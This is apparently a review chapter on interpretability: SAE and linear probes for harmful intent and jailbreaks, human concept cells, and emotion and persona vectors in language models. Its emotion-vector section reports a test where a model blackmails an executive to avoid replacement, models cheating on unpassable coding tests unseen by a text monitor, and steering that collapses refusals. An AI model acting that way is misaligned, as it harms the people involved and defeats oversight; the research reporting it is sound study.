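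The task was harder than spotting dangerous words. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only for something like its word count. The right answer therefore depended partly on a relation, namely what the user wanted the model to do with the text.

The researchers trained their probes on 4,046 prompts. They then tested them on 1,014 prompts of the same kind and on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. They had expected probes that used only a few SAE latents to transfer better, because such probes would have less room to pick up accidental patterns. The opposite happened:

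| Probe | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Prompts from other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC 1.0 | AUROC above 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Could not fit them | Worse than the linear probe | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 latents | Near-perfect | Near-perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Some of the information was missing from the SAE's output. An ordinary linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations had an AUROC only 0.002 lower on prompts of the same kind, but 0.048 lower on prompts from other datasets.

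Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, in which case using fewer latents would not guard against them. The Gemma Scope SAEs in this comparison come from the same collection in which Chanin and colleagues found absorption, so they could plausibly contain a general "harmful" latent that fails to fire on some harmful inputs.

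Sam Marks, who ran the XOR experiment described earlier, objects to treating this as a test of SAEs. He argues that even with a perfect dictionary, probes with few latents might not transfer better than ordinary ones, because a good classifier may need many concepts. One of the researchers replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that a gap this large means the SAE failed to find the right concept. In the researcher's view, either harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or the SAE is poor. Marks is right that the gap alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. The loss in the reconstructions is harder to explain his way, since that probe could use everything the SAE had kept.

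The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the researchers had used them to help clean the data. One of the best latents for separating the two groups of prompts responded to question marks, which only the harmless prompts contained. The researchers removed such differences before the final tests, so the ordinary probe could not use them.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary probes when data was scarce, unbalanced, wrongly labelled or different from the training data. Smith and colleagues describe the results as broadly similar to their own, with SAE probes only rarely doing better. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that such negative results concern concepts researchers already had in mind, while SAEs have done better at finding concepts nobody had specified.

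The ordinary probe's success is more relevant to the question of a ceiling than the SAE's failure. A single weighted sum could detect a user's harmful intent almost perfectly, even in unfamiliar jailbreaks. That direction may well be a sum of many simpler ones, and the experiment did not test whether the model uses it. The experiment also concerned the intent of a user whose words the model had just read, which is probably easier to represent than the model's own intent.

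### How much a missing latent matters

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a direction for deceptive intent, then searches an SAE and finds no clean latent for it. If SAEs recover only 9% of features, as Korznikov and colleagues found on artificial data, the search would fail 91% of the time even if the direction existed. Assuming the SAE never produces a clean latent without such a direction, the chance falls only to 0.91/(0.91 + 1), or about 48%. If SAEs recovered 60% of features, roughly the share of London boroughs with a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, the chance would fall to 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. The true recovery rate for abstract properties is unknown, but absorption and rarity probably make it lower than for boroughs.

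A missing latent matters to an auditor who has only the dictionary, because the concept will not appear on a list of latents and switching off one latent will not remove it. Showing a ceiling in the model itself would require a property that a nonlinear classifier can read from the activations on new kinds of data, but that no linear probe can read at any layer or token.

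## Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe

Neuroscientists have found single neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person, whether that person is photographed, drawn or named. They found them despite having no dictionary of latents to search and being able to record only a tiny share of the brain's neurons. These concept cells are in the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of each half of the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is central to memory. They are highly abstract in the sense of being invariant to the form of the input. It is less clear how neurons represent categories, relations and other people's beliefs, and recent recordings partly conflict.

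### How researchers record single neurons

Drugs fail to control the seizures of about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Some of these patients could benefit from surgery, and if other tests can't locate the source of the seizures, surgeons implant electrodes and monitor the patient for days or weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers use this time to record from individual neurons. A bundle of eight wires, each 40 micrometres wide, extends a few millimetres past the tip of each electrode and picks up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons.

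Each wire picks up spikes from several neurons, so software sorts them by shape. In one 16-minute recording, one wire picked up 17,439 spikes. About 4% came from a neuron that responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin, and 1% came from one that responded to the Taj Mahal. The response to the Taj Mahal was invisible until the researchers separated that neuron's spikes from the rest.

To find out what the neurons respond to, researchers show the patient about 100 pictures, six times each. They choose pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals, relatives and friends that the patient knows well. A few hours later, they run further tests with the pictures that caused a response.

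### One person in many forms

Quian Quiroga and colleagues used this method in the 2005 study that made concept cells famous. One neuron responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Neurons in the study also tended to respond to a person's written name. In 2009 the group found responses to names spoken by a computer.

The cells also respond to some things that are only associated with the person. Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, note that the Aniston neuron responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. Another neuron responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. A third responded to the Sydney Opera House and a Bahá'í temple in India, and the patient did not distinguish between the two buildings.

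So the cells seem to respond to what the patient thinks a picture shows. In another experiment, researchers blended the faces of Whoopi Goldberg and Bob Marley into ambiguous pictures. A neuron that normally responded to Goldberg responded strongly when the patient recognised her in the blend, but not when the patient saw Marley.

With only six showings of each picture, the early studies could not tell whether a neuron responded equally to different pictures of the same person. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, therefore used 30 showings. For each person, they had three photographs, the written name and the spoken name. Of the 450 units they recorded in six patients, 35 responded to at least one person. (A unit is a neuron, or sometimes a few neurons whose spikes the software can't separate.)

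These responses were close to all-or-none. A decoder could tell from the strength of a response which picture the patient was seeing in only 7 of the 35 units. Names were easier to tell apart from pictures, mainly because responses to names came later. The researchers found 47 cases of a unit responding to a particular person. The response generalised across photographs in 77% of these cases, but in only 28% of them did it also extend to both the written and the spoken name. Full invariance across pictures, text and speech therefore occurs, but it is not typical, even among neurons that respond to a person.

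### Why they are not grandmother cells

In the 1960s, the neuroscientists Jerzy Konorski and Jerome Lettvin each proposed that single neurons or small groups of neurons might represent particular things. Lettvin's example was a cell that responds to one's grandmother. In the extreme version of this idea, each concept has one neuron, and that neuron responds to nothing else.

Concept cells don't fit that description, because one cell can respond to more than one concept and many cells respond to the same concept. In the 2020 experiment, seven of the 35 responsive units responded to more than one person, including one that responded to three television celebrities. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that a familiar concept activates about 0.2% of the neurons in the medial temporal lobe, or 200,000 out of every 100 million.

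Many neurons must respond to each concept, because if each concept had a single neuron among many millions, researchers would almost never find one. The 2020 experiment recorded about 28 units per session. If each unit has a 0.2% chance of responding to any one concept, a set of 100 pictures should produce about 28 × 100 × 0.002 = 5.6 responses.

The same estimate suggests that each neuron responds to many concepts. If the average concept activates 0.2% of neurons, the average neuron must respond to 0.2% of concepts. For someone who knows 10,000 people, places and things, that is 20 concepts per neuron. If researchers tested such a neuron on 100 of these concepts, chosen at random, it would have an 18% chance of responding to at least one. If it did respond, it would respond to exactly one about 90% of the time, so it could seem to respond to a single concept when it actually responds to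 20.

The 0.2% estimate also depends on which neurons and pictures researchers sample. Neurons in this region respond more often to personally relevant pictures, so the estimate may be too high for less familiar concepts. Nearly silent neurons are easy to miss, and missing them makes the responsive share look larger than it is. Reber and colleagues add that earlier studies often selected units by strict response criteria, which may have made all-or-none responses seem more common than they are.

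The set of concepts a neuron responds to can also change quickly. Kubska and Kamiński describe an experiment with a neuron that responded to one picture but not another, for example to Jennifer Aniston but not the Eiffel Tower. The researchers then showed the patient a composite picture of Aniston at the tower. After several showings, the neuron responded to the tower as well.

### Categories in the whole population

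Reber and colleagues analysed all 4,917 units they recorded, to avoid selecting neurons in advance. They showed 25 patients the same 100 pictures, ten in each of ten categories, such as birds, flowers, clothes and musical instruments. Only 785 units (16%) clearly responded to any picture. Among these, the share that responded to just one picture ranged from 35% in the parahippocampal cortex to 57% in the hippocampus.

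Many of the responsive units, judged one at a time, seemed to represent something narrow. The researchers got a different result when they analyzed the units in a region together. They combined the units from all patients as if they belonged to one brain, and described each picture by a list of numbers, one for each unit's response. An algorithm then grouped the pictures by the similarity of their lists, without being told the categories.

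In the amygdala, this recovered the ten categories except for one computer, which ended up nearer the musical instruments. The algorithm also placed fruit near prepared food, and birds near insects and wild animals. Four measures of physical similarity between the pictures produced no such groups. In the hippocampus, natural things were clearly separate from man-made ones. This separation may partly reflect the task, because the patients had to press a button to say whether each object was natural or man-made.

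Even units that did not clearly respond to any picture had more similar activity for pictures in the same category than for pictures in different categories. Information about categories is therefore spread over small changes in the activity of many neurons, which a search for strong responses would miss.

After learning each category from half of its pictures, the classifiers identified the other half far better than chance in every region, and did best in the amygdala. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2020), in *Correction*, later reported that they had misstated the time window for measuring responses and had used the wrong window in the analysis that identified pictures from single showings. Repeating that analysis with the correct window changed the results very little.

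If a linear classifier can read a category in this way, the weights that separate, for example, birds from everything else are a single direction in the space of neural activity. By Cover's count, though, fitting the training pictures is not evidence that the activity encodes the category, because the amygdala list had 1,392 numbers per picture and there were only 100 pictures.

The test on new pictures is much better evidence. If every neuron responded to only one picture, a classifier trained on five birds would give weight to the neurons for those five, and a sixth bird would activate none of them. Since the classifiers did recognise new birds, some neurons must change their activity for many birds. Pictures in the same category therefore share a component of population activity, even though many of the strongest individual responses are to a single picture.

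This is good evidence for a "bird" direction, but weaker evidence for an "animal" one. A stricter test would be to train a classifier to separate birds from clothes, then check whether it also separates insects from furniture. Bernardi and colleagues used this kind of cross-condition test in monkeys.

### Regions of feature space

A single neuron in the medial temporal lobe usually doesn't follow a direction in the space of visual features. In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) compared two possible codes. A neuron with an axis code fires more as a picture moves along a line in feature space. A neuron with a region code fires more for pictures inside a bounded area of that space than for pictures on any side of it.

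In their first experiment, they showed 500 pictures from 50 categories to 15 patients and analysed 874 neurons. They took each picture's visual features from an artificial image network and arranged the pictures on a two-dimensional map. About 10% of the neurons had a region code, with regions covering roughly 2% to 10% of the map. Only 3.2% had an axis code, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Other studies have found axis codes in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an earlier stage of visual processing.

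Some neurons responded according to visual similarity even when it conflicted with the category. One neuron that responded to chairs also responded to a picture labelled "apple", which showed apples in an indoor scene and was among the chairs on the map. Other neurons were harder to explain by visual similarity. Of the 82 neurons that responded to several categories, 37 responded to categories in separate parts of the map.

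A region code can be compatible with feature directions, because a nonlinear step can turn a region in one brain area into a direction in the next, as the rectified units did for lies. Suppose a neuron fires only for objects of medium size. No weighted sum of size can pick out those objects, because both smaller and larger ones lie outside the range. But the neuron's firing rate is a single number, which the next area can read with a single weight.

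The conclusion also depends on the map, which comes from an image network trained to label objects. A neuron could follow an axis for a property that such a network doesn't represent well, such as how edible something is. Linear models work better on signals that each reflect the average firing of many neurons. Wang, Brunner and colleagues (2026) fitted linear models to such signals in *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*. Semantic features predicted the signal at 13% of the visually responsive sites in the medial temporal lobe, compared with 5% expected by chance.

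### Word meaning spread over many neurons

Studies of natural speech have found a code that looks even less like one neuron per concept. For *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus* (2025), Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons while people listened to stories. Each neuron responded to words from several unrelated categories, and the pattern of activity across neurons carried the meaning. The more two words differed in meaning, the more their patterns generally differed. This held when the researchers measured meaning with a language model that takes context into account, but the relationship reversed when they used fixed word vectors, which ignore context.

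*Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes a larger analysis of 498 neurons in 15 patients, who heard 7,346 words of podcasts. The researchers sorted the responses into 13 modules, each with different preferred words. If these were groups of concept cells, the preferred words in each module should have had related meanings. That was true of only one module. The words in eight were about as varied in meaning as a random sample, and those in the other four were even more varied.

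Yan and Hayden interpret this as support for superposition in the brain. Mixed responses alone can't establish that, as *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains for artificial networks. For example, a network with two neurons could represent "dog" along (1, 1) and "music" along (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, but there would be no superposition, because the two directions are at right angles and there are only as many features as neurons.

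These results don't rule out concept cells. If 0.2% of neurons respond to a given concept, a sample of 498 neurons should contain about one that does, and the podcasts may never have mentioned the people to whom the sampled concept cells respond most. The picture studies looked for strong responses to very familiar things, while the speech studies measured how every neuron's activity varied across thousands of mostly ordinary words. The same region could contain a few highly selective cells and many broadly tuned ones. But simulated populations of only concept cells did not reproduce Yan and Hayden's data, so concept cells alone can't account for how the hippocampus represents words.

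The spread-out code may also generalise across languages. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* reports that some neurons in a small group of people fluent in English and Spanish had correlated responses to equivalent words, such as "earth" and "tierra". But Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus*, found that some neurons mainly follow the sound of speech, so not all hippocampal activity during speech is abstract.

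### Comparisons and pronouns

The concept cells described so far represent things, but some also become active when a task relates their concept to something else. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) asked 12 patients to compare two pictures shown one after the other, typically by judging which of the two things was bigger. They identified 61 concept neurons, each of which responded to one of the four pictures in the session and to its name in a question.

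One of these neurons responded to a picture of a tie but not to one of a strawberry. When the tie came first and the patient had to compare it with the strawberry, the neuron became active again during the strawberry picture, about 400 milliseconds later than its usual response. Of the 61 neurons, 33 behaved this way. The effect disappeared when patients saw the same kind of sequence but only had to count red crosses or compare both pictures with a third thing. It was also not significant when they compared only the brightness of the pictures.

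So the neuron's activity depended on whether the tie was part of a comparison of meaning. But from this response alone, one could not tell the result of the comparison, i.e. whether the tie was bigger or smaller than the strawberry.

A later study of 3,109 neurons in 16 patients, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026), found neurons that represent the type of comparison patients were asked to make. One was active during every picture if the question had been which thing was older. The activity of 200 neurons depended on the question and that of 597 depended on the picture, including 73 that depended on both. Only 50 of the 3,109 neurons responded to specific combinations of a picture and a question.

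Linear classifiers trained to identify the question while some pictures were shown also worked while others were shown. The type of comparison is therefore abstract by the cross-condition test. The neurons represent the type of comparison separately from the pictured things, which lets the same question apply to any pair.

Pronouns are another case in which a neuron's response can't depend on the visible word alone, since "she" can refer to any woman. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as patients read, cells that responded to a particular noun became active again at a later pronoun that referred to it. Similarly, the addition latent's activity on a function's name in Claude 3 Sonnet depends on a definition elsewhere in the text. In both cases, a single unit's activity reflects what a word refers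 to, as determined by earlier processing.

### Does context change the responses?

If a neuron's response to a person changed from one situation to another, a direction found in one situation might fail in the next. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, used short stories to test whether responses change in this way. In each session, patients usually learned two stories about each of two people. For example, a patient might meet the actor Jackie Chan at a waterfall at Christmas in one story, and at another time and place in the other.

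Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one person than to the other, or in five cases to a place, while patients learned the stories. For 32 of the 33, the response did not differ significantly between the two stories. When patients later recalled the stories aloud, none of the 22 units the researchers could still analyse distinguished between the two stories. A decoder using all the units in a session identified the person 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

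Yan and Hayden report the opposite for words in podcasts. In all 15 patients, which words a neuron responded to changed from story to story. Selecting strongly responsive neurons can't fully explain the disagreement, because the 704 other units in the 2025 experiment didn't distinguish between the stories either. The kind of context may matter more, since a word such as "bank" can change its meaning with the words around it, while Jackie Chan is the same person wherever he appears. An analysis of thousands of words could also detect small changes that two people in four stories would not reveal.

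The podcast study found that the distances between the population's responses to different words stayed similar from story to story, even as individual neurons changed. Similar distances don't guarantee similar directions, so the population's code may still change between stories. If the whole pattern rotated by 90 degrees, for example, the step from "cat" to "dog" could be (1, 0) in one story and (0, 1) in another. Every distance would stay the same, but the cosine between the two steps would be 0, and a probe trained on the first story would fail on the second. Measuring the parallelism score across stories would show whether the directions change.

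### Neurons that track another person's beliefs

The nearest evidence on mental states comes from outside the medial temporal lobe. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, recorded 212 neurons in the upper frontal lobe of 11 people. Participants heard short stories and answered a question about each. In one story, the participant and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and the participant moves the jar to a cupboard. The question is where Tom thinks the jar is. In another version, the jar stays on the table, so Tom's belief is true.

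A linear classifier could decode whether Tom's belief was true or false from the activity of any one of 49 neurons (23%). Chance would produce about 5 such neurons. The researchers then checked whether the same neurons responded to anything that had merely changed or gone out of date.

| What the classifier had to distinguish | Accuracy of these neurons together (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Another person's false belief from a true one | 78% |
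| Tom not seeing the jar move from Tom watching through a window | 77% |
| An out-of-date photograph from an accurate one | 50% |
| The participant's own imagined false belief from a true one | 49% |

The second row is a strong control, because the jar moves in both cases and only Tom's knowledge differs. The third row shows that the neurons don't respond to every mismatch between past and present. Decoding accuracy was 72% when participants answered correctly and 56% when they answered wrongly. This suggests that the activity matters for working out what Tom believes, though the evidence is correlational.

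A belief is false when it differs from the facts, so detecting one takes the same form of comparison as detecting a lie. But the experiment may not require the brain to make that comparison. In the example stories, Tom's belief is false whenever the jar has moved and Tom did not see it move. A weighted sum can usually detect an "and" of two cues like this, unlike an XOR. To force the comparison, the stories would also need to include cases where Tom starts with a wrong belief and the jar then moves to where he thinks it is.

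The last row matters for whether one direction could represent mental states in general. In recordings of another 112 neurons, 31 distinguished the participant's own true beliefs from false ones, but these were largely different neurons from the ones for other people's beliefs. So a direction for "Tom is mistaken" may not detect "I was mistaken", although the two differ only in whose belief is false. The study also doesn't test deception, since Tom is wrong about the jar without anyone lying to him.

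### Comparing a neuron with a direction in a model

A concept cell is more like an SAE latent than an arbitrary direction, because the cell and the latent are both inactive most of the time, respond to few inputs and can't have negative activity. The closest match in the brain to a linear probe is a linear classifier over many neurons.

The evidence from models can be stronger, because researchers can test a direction by steering the model along it. The experiments described here only recorded neurons, so they can't show that the brain uses a direction a classifier finds. When researchers combine neurons from different patients, they are also analyzing a pattern that no single brain produced. A model's weights normally stay fixed while researchers study it, whereas a patient's neurons can acquire a new association during the experiment.

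The small samples make it especially hard to learn anything from a failed search. Suppose one neuron in 10,000 in some region responded specifically to deceptive intent. A study that recorded 500 neurons there would have a 95% chance of including none of these responsive neurons, even if it used the right stories.

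## Emotions and character traits

Researchers have recorded and steered a language model's activations for emotions and character traits. The resulting directions are among the most abstract that anyone has linked to behaviour, and they are a good test of how much researchers can prove by steering.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions of 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They computed each emotion's vector by taking the average for its own stories and subtracting the average for all emotions. Finally, they removed from each vector the directions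 along which activations vary most on emotionally neutral text.

Subtracting the overall average removes whatever all the stories have in common, so each vector describes how one emotion differs from the rest. Suppose the averages for three emotions are (4, 1), (4, −1) and (1, 0). The overall average is (3, 0), so the vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0). These vectors add up to zero, so steering toward the first two emotions equally is the same as steering away from the third.

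The instructions for the stories banned the emotion's name and its synonyms, but that is a weak safeguard against word-level cues. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that averaging static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context, is enough to identify the emotion in stories on new topics. A story about a desperate man who has lost his job and his wife contains many words that often occur near "desperate".

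Sofroniew and colleagues have better evidence from prompts whose wording barely changes. In one, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The user sounds equally cheerful at both doses, but the higher one is life-threatening. In the later layers, the model's activation along the "terrified" vector was higher for the dangerous dose, most clearly at the colon just before the model's reply. A static vector for that colon would be identical in both versions, so the difference must come from how the model processed the context.

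The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and turned its answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activation without steering had predicted the model's preferences.

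A more dramatic test used a fictional company where the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the activations' usual length raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0%. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, with 0% when added and 66% when subtracted. (The researchers used an earlier version of the model, because the final one recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone.)

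Steering with the desperation vector also affected cheating on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The cheating rate rose from about 5% with the vector strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. In one example, the steered model cheated while its written reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion, so a monitor that read only the text could have missed the cause.

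Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions, and stress that they do not imply that the model feels anything.

### Whose emotion?

In a conversation, the user may be afraid while the assistant is calm. To find out how the model distinguishes the two speakers' emotions, the researchers generated dialogues in which each speaker's emotion was chosen independently. They then extracted separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns.

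The vectors for the user's emotion on the user's turn and the assistant's emotion on the assistant's turn were very similar. So were the two sets of vectors for the emotion of the person who was not speaking. But the vectors for "the current speaker is afraid" and "the other speaker is afraid" were nearly perpendicular. Replacing the user and assistant with two generic characters gave the same result.

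This resembles the Othello network's directions for "my stone" and "your stone". Let *p* be the reading for fear in the present speaker and *o* the reading for fear in the other speaker. Let *u* be +1 on the user's turn and −1 on the assistant's. The user's fear is then

$$\frac{p+o}{2} + \frac{u\,(p-o)}{2}$$

The second term is a product, so no weighted sum of *p*, *o* and *u* can correctly indicate in every case whether the user is afraid. A monitor would have to switch between directions whenever the speaker changed, unless the model also computed the user's fear separately. Sofroniew and colleagues found no significant evidence of directions reserved for the user or the assistant.

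The model can still attach an emotion to a particular person. In 16 test cases, a text described two people with different emotions and later referred back to them. When "her" referred to a calm friend, the reading for calm was low in early layers and rose in later ones. As with the hippocampal cells that respond to pronouns, the model has to retrieve something the word itself does not express.

### Valence, arousal and 171 directions

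Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Joy and contentment are both pleasant, but joy is more intense. To see whether the model's emotion vectors follow the same pattern, Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

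The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of valence. The second accounted for 15% and had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. These correlations cover the 45 emotions for which the researchers had human ratings. The remaining 59% of the variance reflects other distinctions.

Some of those distinctions affect behaviour. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and tense, yet the model blackmailed more often when the researchers added the desperation direction or subtracted the nervousness direction. Adding either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail. If only valence and arousal mattered, emotions similar in both should have had similar effects.

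Each emotion therefore has a distinct direction that can have its own effects, but these directions are not independent, because the vectors of similar emotions overlap. A reading for "guilty" may partly reflect shame or sadness, and steering toward guilt will tend to raise those readings too.

The participation ratio measures how many directions effectively share the variance. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, so shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give 1/(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or about 2.7. For the 171 emotion vectors in Google's Gemma 2 models, the ratio is between 6.9 and 8.4. Most of the emotions must therefore be mixtures of a much smaller set of components, like jealousy in CLIP, though each mixture is still a single direction.

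A meaningful direction can also be a weighted sum of several principal components. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 27 emotions from Llama 3.1-8B. The best single component correlated at only 0.54 with the model's own ratings of arousal, while a weighted sum of several components reached 0.87. With only 27 emotions to fit, a high correlation is easy to get by chance. On a separate set of 44,728 words, the arousal direction's correlation with human ratings peaked at 0.23, compared with 0.71 for valence. But steering along the arousal direction made the model's text more or less intense, so the direction was not simply an accident of the fit.

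The emotions may also lie on a curve. Very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense, so plotting arousal against valence gives a V shape. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) found modest curvature of this kind in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, but concluded that a linear description is a good approximation.

### Depth, size and instruction tuning

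Anthropic did not release the stories or the model's weights, so other researchers have repeated the work on open models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which had no training as an assistant. The first component correlated with valence at 0.72. The correlation with arousal reached 0.67 only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated.

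In an October follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes, examining each network about two-thirds of the way through.

| Model | Variance on first component | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
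| 2B base | 31.6% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 6.9 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 0.76 | 0.36 | 6.9 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 7.3 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 0.78 | 0.55 | 7.6 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 8.4 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 0.77 | 0.58 | 8.3 |

Hollowell predicted that the first component would explain more of the variance in larger models, but it explained less. The valence axis was equally good at every model size, and a simple classifier picked the right emotion out of 171 with about the same accuracy. So larger models do not seem to compress emotions into fewer directions, at least in this family. The comparison does not isolate size, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the 27B model from scratch.

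The arousal correlation seems to improve with model size, but this depends on the choice of layer. Moving one layer deeper in the 2B base model raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.66, nearly the whole difference between the smallest and largest base models. Instruction tuning changed the valence and arousal correlations by less than the threshold Hollowell had set in advance, but that threshold was stricter than necessary, so small effects remain possible.

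Much of the geometry is present before the first layer. Hollowell repeated the analysis using averages of the fixed vectors that each model assigns to its tokens. The correlation was already about 0.5 for valence, but only 0.12 to 0.18 for arousal. Valence therefore depends largely on which words a story uses, while the layers contribute most of the arousal axis. Abstractness doesn't explain this difference, since an emotion's pleasantness seems no more concrete than its intensity.

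Hollowell also tested when a vector becomes readable as a word, by projecting it onto the model's vocabulary. In the 2B and 9B models, the word for a typical emotion ranked in the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens from the first layer. In the 27B models, it did not reach the top 10,000 until layer 23 of 46. The valence pattern appeared much earlier, so someone who looked only for readable words would have placed the concept in too late a layer.

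Other models show different patterns. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports peak valence correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. In Apertus, valence appeared on the first component only in the second half of the network. In Gemma, it peaked early and then largely disappeared from that component, although the overall arrangement of emotions stayed similar. The valence direction also changed between layers, so a probe or steering vector from one layer may fail at another. The study used only nine stories per emotion, so some of this variation between layers may be noise.

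### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

A trait such as sycophancy (insincere flattery of the user) should show up throughout a conversation, while an emotion may last for only a sentence. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find directions for traits. Given a trait and a short description of it, the system writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that don't. The main tests covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

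Steering with each vector produced the corresponding trait. When the researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged a trait, the activation along its vector before the response began predicted how strongly the response would show it. After further training, changes in the models' behaviour strongly correlated with shifts along the relevant vectors. This is better evidence than steering alone, because nobody had forced the activations in that direction.

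The traits are hard to change separately. Training a model on wrong answers to math problems increased evil, sycophancy and hallucination together. Subtracting a persona vector after such training reduced the unwanted trait, but also made the model worse on a general knowledge test. Adding the vector during training worked better, because fitting the data then required less change to the model's weights in that direction. Sofroniew and colleagues found that subtracting the "loving" or "calm" emotion vector made Claude less sycophantic but harsher.

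The summary of *Persona vectors* leaves open whether overlap between two vectors predicts that their traits will occur together, and whether linear methods miss some traits. The contrast used to find the vectors also has a weakness, because a model that gives evil answers is departing from its usual character, and the "evil" vector could partly measure that departure.

Later work found a direction for how far a model departs from its usual assistant character. According to Anthropic, researchers prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 characters, from editor to ghost. They subtracted the average activation for the other characters from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result, the Assistant Axis, closely matched the first principal component of the whole set of characters. Base models had a very similar axis, with its assistant end associated with therapists,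 consultants and coaches.

Steering models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more willing to take on other identities, and strong steering sometimes made them speak in a mystical style. In a test with 1,100 jailbreak attempts, steering toward the assistant end reduced harmful answers. A gentler method, which intervened only when the activation left its normal range along the axis, cut harmful answers by about half without reducing scores on capability tests. Without steering, models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and drifted away in therapy-like or philosophical ones.

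The axis measures how far the model has moved from the assistant, but not which character it has moved toward. Ghosts, hermits and leviathans are all near the far end, and only some of the distant characters readily complied with harmful requests. A low reading is a useful warning but doesn't identify a particular intention.

### From steering to representation

Adding a direction can produce a trait even if the direction does not represent that trait. In the blackmail experiment, adding the "desperate" vector increased blackmail, but it also increased cheating at programming, and the vector came from stories about desperate people. It most plausibly represents something that makes blackmail more likely, rather than blackmail itself.

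Sun and colleagues found an even looser connection between arousal and refusal, which are clearly different concepts. Raising arousal reduced refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark from 87% to 5%, and lowering it raised refusals on a set of other prompts from 20% to 86%. The researchers suggest that words such as "sorry" and "can't" differ in valence and arousal from words such as "sure", so steering changes which words are likely to begin the answer, and the rest of the answer follows from them.

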